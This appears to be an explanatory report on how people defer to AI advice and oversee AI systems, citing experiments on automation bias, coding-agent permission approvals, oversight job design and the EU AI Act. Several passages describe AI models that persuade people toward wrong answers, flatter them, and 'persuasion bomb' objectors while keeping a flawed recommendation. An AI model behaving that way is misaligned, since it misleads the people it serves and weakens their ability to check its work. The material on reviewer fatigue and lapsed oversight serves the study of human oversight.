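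More worryingly, people with the assistant were on average 77% confident in their answers, compared with 65% for those working alone, but were only about 5 points more accurate. Those who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with AI advice admit ignorance less often, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate.

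### What changes when AI gets better

Shaw and Nave's assistant was wrong about half the time because they told it to be. Current models make far fewer mistakes on such puzzles. A simple calculation from the first experiment shows how a better assistant would change the comparison, if people went on consulting and following it as they did there:

pair's accuracy = 31.5% + 39.5% × AI's accuracy

| AI alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
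|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | +5 | +1 |
| 70% | 59% | +13 | −11 |
| 90% | 67% | +21 | −23 |

As the AI improves, people gain more from it but fall further behind it. In practice they would probably consult a better assistant more often, which would narrow the gap. Most of the gap in this example arises because people did not always consult the assistant. When it was set to be right, they still got 29% of the puzzles wrong, and about 25 of those 29 percentage points came from puzzles on which they had not consulted it.

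When the AI is better than the person, synergy depends on whether the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Suppose the insurance analyst's assistant gets four of 200 figures wrong. If she corrects two of them but wrongly changes three of the 196 correct ones, the report has five errors, one more than if she had left it alone. With a more accurate assistant, she would have fewer errors to correct and more correct figures she could wrongly change.

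Some researchers doubt that doctors improve on the best AI systems. Medical Economics describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together. This fits the pooled results, but it need not always hold, because a doctor who usually accepts the AI's answer and overrules it only with strong evidence could still do better than the AI alone.

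### Learning when to trust an assistant

People might judge advice better if they found out afterwards whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked into this in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* by re-examining the 74 papers behind the pooled results. A typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice. Only ten of the 74 papers reported telling any participants which answers were correct.

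Synergy averaged +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though the difference could be due to chance. The gap was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. In those, synergy averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. An explanation may simply make advice more convincing until people learn from feedback how often a convincing explanation is wrong.

Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The +0.30 comes from 24 results and could be due to chance, although the −0.31 is more certain. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways.

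In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) assigned feedback at random. In one of their four experiments, 420 students answered 30 questions, mainly on physics, logic and probability, and said how sure they were. They then went through five of the questions again with advice from an AI. The AI's first four answers were all correct for some students and all wrong for others.

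The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always answered it wrong. Some students discussed each question with the AI, while others saw only its answer. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer to the fifth question.

| AI's first four answers | Discussion, with feedback | Discussion, no feedback | Answer only, with feedback | Answer only, no feedback |
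|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| All wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Students who got feedback learned to distrust a bad assistant. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times.

But students also learned from feedback to trust a good assistant, and two-thirds of them then followed its wrong advice. Their trust was reasonable, since the assistant had just been right four times in a row. Office workers are more likely to have a good assistant that sometimes makes mistakes than one that is always wrong. They can learn from feedback how reliable a tool is in general, but not which new answer is wrong.

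Shaw and Nave tested payment and feedback together in an experiment with 450 people. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they got from the assistant, while the others rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, so they had not just become more suspicious.

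Even so, they followed more than half of the wrong advice. Each person also tried one puzzle without AI, and the incentives and feedback improved those results too. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles without AI and 45.5% when the AI was set to be wrong, a gap of about 19 points, compared with about 12 points in the other group. Paying people and telling them their results made them more accurate, but a faulty assistant still lowered their accuracy by at least as much as it did in the other group.

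Few jobs give feedback this quickly. The analyst may learn only months later, if someone complains, that a total was wrong, and by then she may not remember whether it came from the assistant or a colleague.

### Assistants that argue their case

In the experiment with students, 42% overall switched to the wrong answer after discussing a question with the AI, compared with 17% of those who saw only its answer. The researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, so these figures show what a persuasive assistant can do when it is wrong, not how often people are misled at work.

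Jones and colleagues also compared AI with human advisers by having 263 people make decisions with advice from either GPT-5 or a human. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, people switched to the AI's answer 83% of the time and to the human's 50% of the time. They had not been told which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those with an AI recognised that it was an AI.

The human advisers were other participants assigned an answer to defend, often on a subject they knew little about, and they wrote much shorter messages. A colleague in the claims department who knows where a number came from would be a stronger competitor.

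A reliable record helped the AI more than it helped human advisers. After the AI had given four right answers, people followed its advice on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% after two right and two wrong. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance. Colleagues who are usually right may therefore get less credit for it than an AI does.

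Professionals who question an AI's answer may also get more argument in response. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied 244 Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment (Stackpole, 2026, *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*). The researchers analysed the conversations of 72 who tried to check the model's work (Walsh, *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*).

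When consultants asked questions or objected, GPT-4 tended to defend its original recommendation with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, praised them and promised to be transparent, but kept the same conclusion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Earlier experiments suggested that assistants are too agreeable, but here GPT-4 was agreeable only in tone.

The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how the consultants responded. Randazzo believes that some people are persuaded and others are worn down until they accept the answer, but counting the model's tactics can't show how often either happens. An honest adviser would also use some of these tactics. A consultant who asks for a justification should get figures and reasoning, which are a problem only if the recommendation is wrong.

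Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, doubts that the business case had a correct answer. He also points out that the model dates from 2023. Newer models may change their answers more readily when challenged, or may produce better arguments for a mistake.

### Doctors who follow bad advice and reject good advice

Doctors follow wrong advice despite their expertise, so the problem isn't limited to students solving puzzles with little at stake and no training in the subject. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

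The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Training in AI does not fully protect doctors from following wrong advice either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They assessed six invented cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations given to one group, while those given to the other had no errors.

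About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, and those who received flawed ones scored significantly lower on reasoning. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether bad advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did compare the two. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were on their own, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

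Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial, 50 doctors worked on written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, which is about 14 points higher than the doctors who used it.

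These doctors may have dismissed the model's suggestions or not asked it the right questions. An employer would need to know which, because telling staff to trust AI more would not help people who never got its best answer.

Experts may also have less to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. The people who gain most from good advice are often the least able to recognise bad advice, so it is hard for an employer to decide who should have the tool.

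The same workplace, and even the same person, can both defer to AI and neglect it. Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong answers the AI gave them, yet did not consult it on about half the puzzles. In the hospital study, radiologists in two of the three departments mostly overruled their tools, whereas Dratsch's radiologists mostly followed theirs. One likely reason is that the hospital's breast specialists had seen years of false alarms, while Dratsch's radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions.

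### Why people defer

Deference often saves effort. A worker who weighs the costs would check an answer when:

chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of checking

If the analyst takes a minute to check each figure and four in 200 are wrong, she spends 50 minutes for each error she finds. If only one in 200 is wrong, she spends 200 minutes. She therefore has less reason to check as the assistant improves, unless each error would do serious harm.

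This calculation can go wrong in two ways. A missed error may mainly harm whoever uses the report next, so she gives it too little weight. And once she stops checking, she no longer learns how often the assistant is wrong, so she may still not check after an update makes it worse.

Some evidence supports the role of effort. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said they enjoyed thinking hard consulted the assistant less and did better when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to check. The bonus for correct answers may also have made checking more worthwhile, but it came with feedback, so it's unclear which of the two had the effect.

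People also follow wrong advice partly because they expect AI to make few mistakes. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on AI from the first question and relied on it less only when they saw it make mistakes. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and become more trusting. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. However, they measured trust after the puzzles, so relying on the assistant may have influenced how much trust people reported.

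Fluent, confident language is a popular explanation for why people follow wrong advice, but it has less direct support. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent language makes people overrate an answer, but notes that the studies it found did not test this directly. The comparison between discussions and bare answers is consistent with this explanation, but the discussions also contained arguments. Researchers could separate the effect of tone from that of argument by giving the same argument in a confident and a hesitant tone.

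Shaw and Nave found no sign that time pressure increased deference. They gave some of their 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. With the assistant available, these people solved 38.9% of the puzzles, while those with no limit solved 51.9%. But the people under time pressure consulted the assistant slightly less often and followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3% against 74.6%).

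This may be because consulting the assistant took time. In many office tools, the AI's draft is already on the screen, but checking it takes time. A deadline could have the opposite effect there, so the result does not show that hurried workers are safe from following wrong advice.

### Whether felt fit increases deference

Good fit might also make people less careful. In the promotion experiment, people who felt the assistant suited them still felt in control even when it had written most of the email. People can miss mistakes even when they feel in control.

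Some evidence suggests that people are more easily influenced by messages adapted to them. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports four studies with 1,788 people in which ChatGPT wrote advertisements and political appeals. Messages matched to a reader's personality or values were more persuasive than general ones. PsyPost's *Scientists demonstrate that AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality* describes similar results for GPT-4 in one-to-one debates.

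These studies concern tastes and opinions, where being persuaded is not necessarily a mistake. In the writing experiment, people used more AI text when it matched their style, which is not necessarily a mistake either. They may have used more because it was better for their purpose.

Jones and colleagues studied flattery using questions that do have right answers. Of the strategies advisers used, flattery had the strongest association with successful persuasion. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so advisers may have praised people who were already starting to agree, in which case the persuasion led to the praise.

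The likeability ratings have a similar problem. People found AI advisers more likeable than human ones and followed them more. But in the first of the four experiments, where participants got feedback, they liked an assistant less if it had kept giving them wrong answers. Being right can make an adviser more likeable, so a link between liking and following does not show that people follow an adviser because they like it.

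People may therefore accept more mistakes from an assistant that feels made for them, but this is unproven. A direct test would give people the same mixture of right and wrong advice from an assistant adapted to either their own writing or a stranger's, and report how often they accepted each kind of advice. If good fit made people accept more advice of both kinds, it would help them with a reliable assistant and harm them with a poor one. If it made them accept more of only the wrong advice, employers would have a much stronger reason to avoid it.

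Workers' preferences may offer some protection. The Microsoft employees wanted an AI that would disagree with them and not flatter them. But people who dislike obvious flattery may still respond to a milder kind, such as being told they have raised an excellent point.

### Thinking first

Designers can try to keep people alert by making them think before they see the AI's answer. According to Choudhuri and colleagues' review of earlier research, Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced overreliance but made people like the tool less. That is understandable, since people have to do some of the work the tool was supposed to save them.

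Employers who choose tools by asking staff which they prefer may end up with the one that requires the least attention, which makes mistakes more likely. In the Penn State experiment, people who had to copy AI text enjoyed the task more than those who wrote their own.

Thinking first is also not enough to prevent deference. All the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered each question before they discussed it, and many still gave up correct answers. Those who were more confident at the start were harder to persuade. An early answer may help mainly when people have good reasons for it, so a quick guess made to get past a compulsory screen might not help much.

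Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's advice could also make people too stubborn. The hospital radiologists worked this way, and in two departments they rarely changed their opinion. To tell whether thinking first is an improvement, researchers have to count the good advice people reject as well as the bad advice they follow.

A later trial with doctors tested warnings instead. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three other language models produced these ratings.

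Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher for their reasoning, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested both kinds of information together, so it can't show whether the general accuracy figure added anything to the traffic light.

The traffic light may also have led the doctors to defer to several other AIs instead of the first one. That helps if the others catch the error, but models can miss the same errors, and a green light on a wrong answer could be worse than no light. The researchers who studied the consultants similarly recommend using separate AI systems to criticise the first one's output. They also advise people to check facts outside the chat, which relies less on one model's judgment of another.

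Some workers have found easier ways to think before they consult AI. The data analyst at the mental health charity decides what a result should look like before she asks ChatGPT for a formula. The insurance analyst could write down a rough estimate of each region's claims costs before she opens the assistant's report. This would take a few minutes a month, and if a figure was far from her estimate, she would have a reason to check the database.

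## Overseeing AI as a job: evidence from working systems

When the insurance analyst compares the assistant's figures with her own estimates, she is checking the report more than writing it. Programmers have moved furthest from writing to checking. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The agent can write the code, so people give instructions and judge the results.

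The pieces of work they have to judge are also getting larger. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, in hours a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Most of METR's tasks involve software.

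A model at that limit still fails half the time, so someone has to identify the failures. Redoing the task to check the result would take more than three working days. Programmers can run automatic tests on code, but nobody can do that with a market analysis or a legal opinion.

### What a reviewer lets through

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the person checking. The numbers are invented.

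errors that get through = outputs × share wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 5% are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors finds 20 and lets 30 through. If she judges the AI by what she has found, she will think it is wrong 2% of the time. The other rows of the table show what could happen as the AI improves.

| Outputs | Share wrong | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
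|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 40% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 10% | 90 |

With the better AI, fewer errors get through even if the reviewer has almost stopped noticing them. But she now catches one error instead of 20, so her employer is paying for very little checking. If the employer also uses the AI to produce ten times as much, more errors get through than before the AI improved.

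Suppose a reviewer reads 50 AI outputs a day and catches 40% of the errors. When 5% of outputs are wrong, she finds one error a day. When 0.5% are wrong, she finds one every two working weeks, and nearly everything she reads in between is fine, so her attention could easily slip. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* argues that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust automation more are less likely to notice when it fails.

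Her skill may decline too. Over a year of 220 working days, she would find about 22 errors instead of 220, so she would get much less practice recognising them. If she no longer does the underlying work herself, she loses her other source of practice. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

An employer could partly address this by planting errors among the outputs, as experimenters do. That would show how many of them the reviewer catches and give her something to find. But she might learn to recognise the planted errors, and somebody would have to make sure none reached a customer.

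### Letting a coding agent run

Coding agents leave records of how closely people supervise them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the use of Claude Code, which at the time asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. New users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

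The rise in automatic approval could mean that people become careless. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post about the study, compares them to someone who triple-locks the door on the first day in a new apartment and leaves it unlocked three months later. The comparison is apt, but the risk does not fall because people have become less careful.

Or people may have found a better way to supervise. Someone who approves every action seldom needs to interrupt, because they can refuse when the agent asks, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. Moving from the first approach to the second would be expected to increase both automatic approvals and interruptions. The Decoder considers the increase in interruptions small, and even experienced users let the agent work uninterrupted in about 91%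 of turns.

The records can't settle the question because they show when people stepped in, but not when they should have. Anthropic acknowledges that some users may simply have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. And experienced users may set harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt.

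Figures from Anthropic's own staff are also hard to interpret. According to gu-log, staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because there was less need or because they were paying less attention.

### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

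The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. People may be more careful with their own projects. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

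Anthropic also had a reason to stress how badly people did, because it was replacing most permission requests with its own automatic check. Even so, people did poorly on commands that were meant to be obvious. At that rate, a reviewer would let through about 43 of the 50 errors in the illustration.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for a whole task. They evidently use their judgment when a question seems worth the thought, although some rejections may reflect taste rather than mistakes in the plan.

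Many users also avoided the requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. An employer who responds to a mistake by adding more approval steps may therefore get less checking.

Fewer, larger decisions seem a better use of people's attention, but reviewing a plan or a finished program can't prevent every kind of harm. A programmer who reads the final code may find a bug in time to fix it, but she would learn too late that the agent had deleted a customer database along the way. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

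### What overseers asked for

People whose employer makes them responsible for checking an AI have less choice about how closely to watch it than programmers have with their agents, and they may have to do it for years. Work design researchers, who study how the content and organisation of a job affect the people doing it, ask what would make such a job tolerable or even satisfying.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with 12 people who had marked student work in programming or psychology. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed the experience and, in a second session, designed a better interface on paper.

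Most markers began by marking every answer again themselves. One said they had "reverted to old habits" because the papers looked like any other exam. The markers soon realised that they could not finish this way, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. Re-marking had some merit, because thinking first can reduce deference, but it saved no time.

Some participants then tried checking only part of the answers. One checked those that had received full marks, which seemed efficient, but felt bad because the only possible correction was to take marks away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and found the work more satisfying. Two people are weak evidence, but the contrast suggests that an employer can make the same checking task feel quite different by giving it a different purpose.

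The participants asked for four things:

- a clear account of their role and responsibilities
- information about what the AI does well and how it reaches its decisions
- a chance to contribute something meaningful
- contact with other overseers, and with the AI

In their paper designs, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it would tempt people to regrade everything. One added a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers with other markers. Several wanted to see how confident the AI was, so they could start with the answers where it was least sure. This would save time, but an overseer who checked only those answers would miss any mistakes the AI was confident about.

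Two groups wanted the AI to seem more like a companion, with a human name or the form of a penguin that danced when a student did well. The researchers warn that a human-like AI could make overseers less impartial. Nobody tested the designs, so the workshops could not show whether this would happen.

Faas and colleagues combined the requests with SMART, a theory of work design in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, allows autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. Mastery is close to competence, and connection with others is close to belonging. They produced a list of 12 points for designers to consider, such as how an overseer can see the effect of a correction.

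### A semester of reading chat logs

Some of the same researchers later tried several of these ideas in a real job. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant had behaved.

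This was action research, in which researchers study a problem, change something and see what happens. One researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings, and the tutors took part in two workshops and answered four questionnaires.

In the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors called the work boring and tiring. They could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also disagreed about what the assistant should do, such as how much of an answer it should give away. One tutor later noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and seen it "as the opposite" in another.

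In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Filter for choosing which conversations to read | Tutors valued the control, though the work stayed repetitive |
| Page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors valued it, and one said it gave "a sense of community" |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Welcome, but tutors wanted them sooner and more often |
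| Saving a conversation for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Gave some tutors a more direct way to correct mistakes, but students could not reply |
| New instructions for the assistant, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors liked seeing an effect, but it happened only once |

Ratings of mastery rose for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. All but one rated the task as equally or less connected with other people than before, even though tutors praised the sharing page in the workshop. The researchers suspect that the page made tutors notice how little contact the task involved. With only eight tutors, though, one or two being in a bad mood near the end of term could have a similar effect on the ratings.

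The study can't show whether oversight got better, because the researchers did not count how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found before or after the changes. Doing so would have been difficult, since nobody had defined what a mistake was. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can provide that definition. Someone in charge of the course has to say how the assistant should behave, or each tutor will apply a different standard.

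The tutors' doubts about their influence were also largely correct. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of their feedback before letting it affect students, so their feedback changed the assistant only once all semester. The tutors could comment on the assistant but rarely correct it, so they had little oversight. An on-screen message about how much their work mattered would have reassured them but misled them.

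The study had no comparison group, and tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The interface introduced all six changes at once, so we can't tell from the ratings which of them helped. The tutors' comments are more informative. Tutors preferred a few features they would use often to many they would rarely use.

Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's explanations, and one used the chats to reflect on their own teaching. The researchers see a risk that an overseer who learns the subject from the AI will come to share its mistakes and become less able to judge it.

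### Who gets the blame

An overseer who misses a mistake may be held responsible for it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four scenario experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. An audit found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member had caused it. Some participants imagined being the employee, and others judged someone else.

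They divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 100 (all the employee's). The table shows the employee's average share.

| Mistake | Whose share | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending, first experiment | Own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Loans that customers could not afford | Own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending, fourth experiment | Own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
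| Discriminatory lending, fourth experiment | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another person's | 65.0 | 53.8 |

In every comparison, the employee got more of the responsibility when the partner was an AI, by 7 to 14 points across the experiments. In the second experiment, a harmless-sounding filing error produced much the same result as falsified financial information.

Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people see an AI as less free to act than a person and therefore less responsible. In their statistical model, this perception accounts for about 5 of the 12 points in the second experiment. They measured the perception but did not vary it, so the judgment about blame may partly have caused it. A simpler possibility is that participants thought someone had to be responsible and saw only one candidate. Similarly, one marker in the grading workshops said "we can't say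 it is the AI".

In the first experiment, participants paired with an AI took slightly less than half of the responsibility. The researchers find it surprising that people accept blame they could have avoided, but these participants mainly gave up the chance to put most of the blame on a colleague.

The scenarios also described the person and the AI as teammates, rather than the person as the AI's overseer. A person whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes might get more of the blame, but these experiments did not test that. They also did not test whether feeling responsible makes people check more carefully, which would be the main argument for holding them responsible.

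Interviews suggest that the problem also exists outside experiments. In *From Tool to Agent*, doctors used AI for advice and made the final decision, but bank staff had to explain to customers why an automated system had approved or refused their loans. The researchers call this "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers answer for outcomes they did not decide. Only five of the 16 people interviewed worked in finance, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

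### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which can include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. An assistant that drafts an internal monthly report would probably not count. *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them.

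The article also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but it does not specify how, or how many errors an overseer must catch. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors with training in AI still reasoned worse when given flawed recommendations.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered through the product laws in Annex I. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

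For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In the illustrative calculation, a second reviewer who also caught 40% of errors would reduce the number missed from 30 to 18, if the two worked independently. But if each relied on the other to check carefully, adding the second reviewer might not reduce that number at all.

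*Article 26* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. An employer who appoints someone with no power to overrule the system would be breaking this rule. The requirement partly addresses the objection from critics of oversight rules that a named overseer without time or authority only takes the blame.

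Proving that an overseer has these things is harder. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart shows who holds the role, but not how many cases they review in an hour, how often they overrule the system or what happens to them when they do. Article 26 does not mention time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

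An overseer could easily lack time. Suppose the insurance company named the analyst as overseer of her assistant, but her deadline left her only 20 minutes to check the 200 figures in its report. At a minute each, she could check 20, chosen at random. If four of the 200 figures were wrong, she would have about a two-in-three chance of finding none of them, even if she made no mistakes in her checks.
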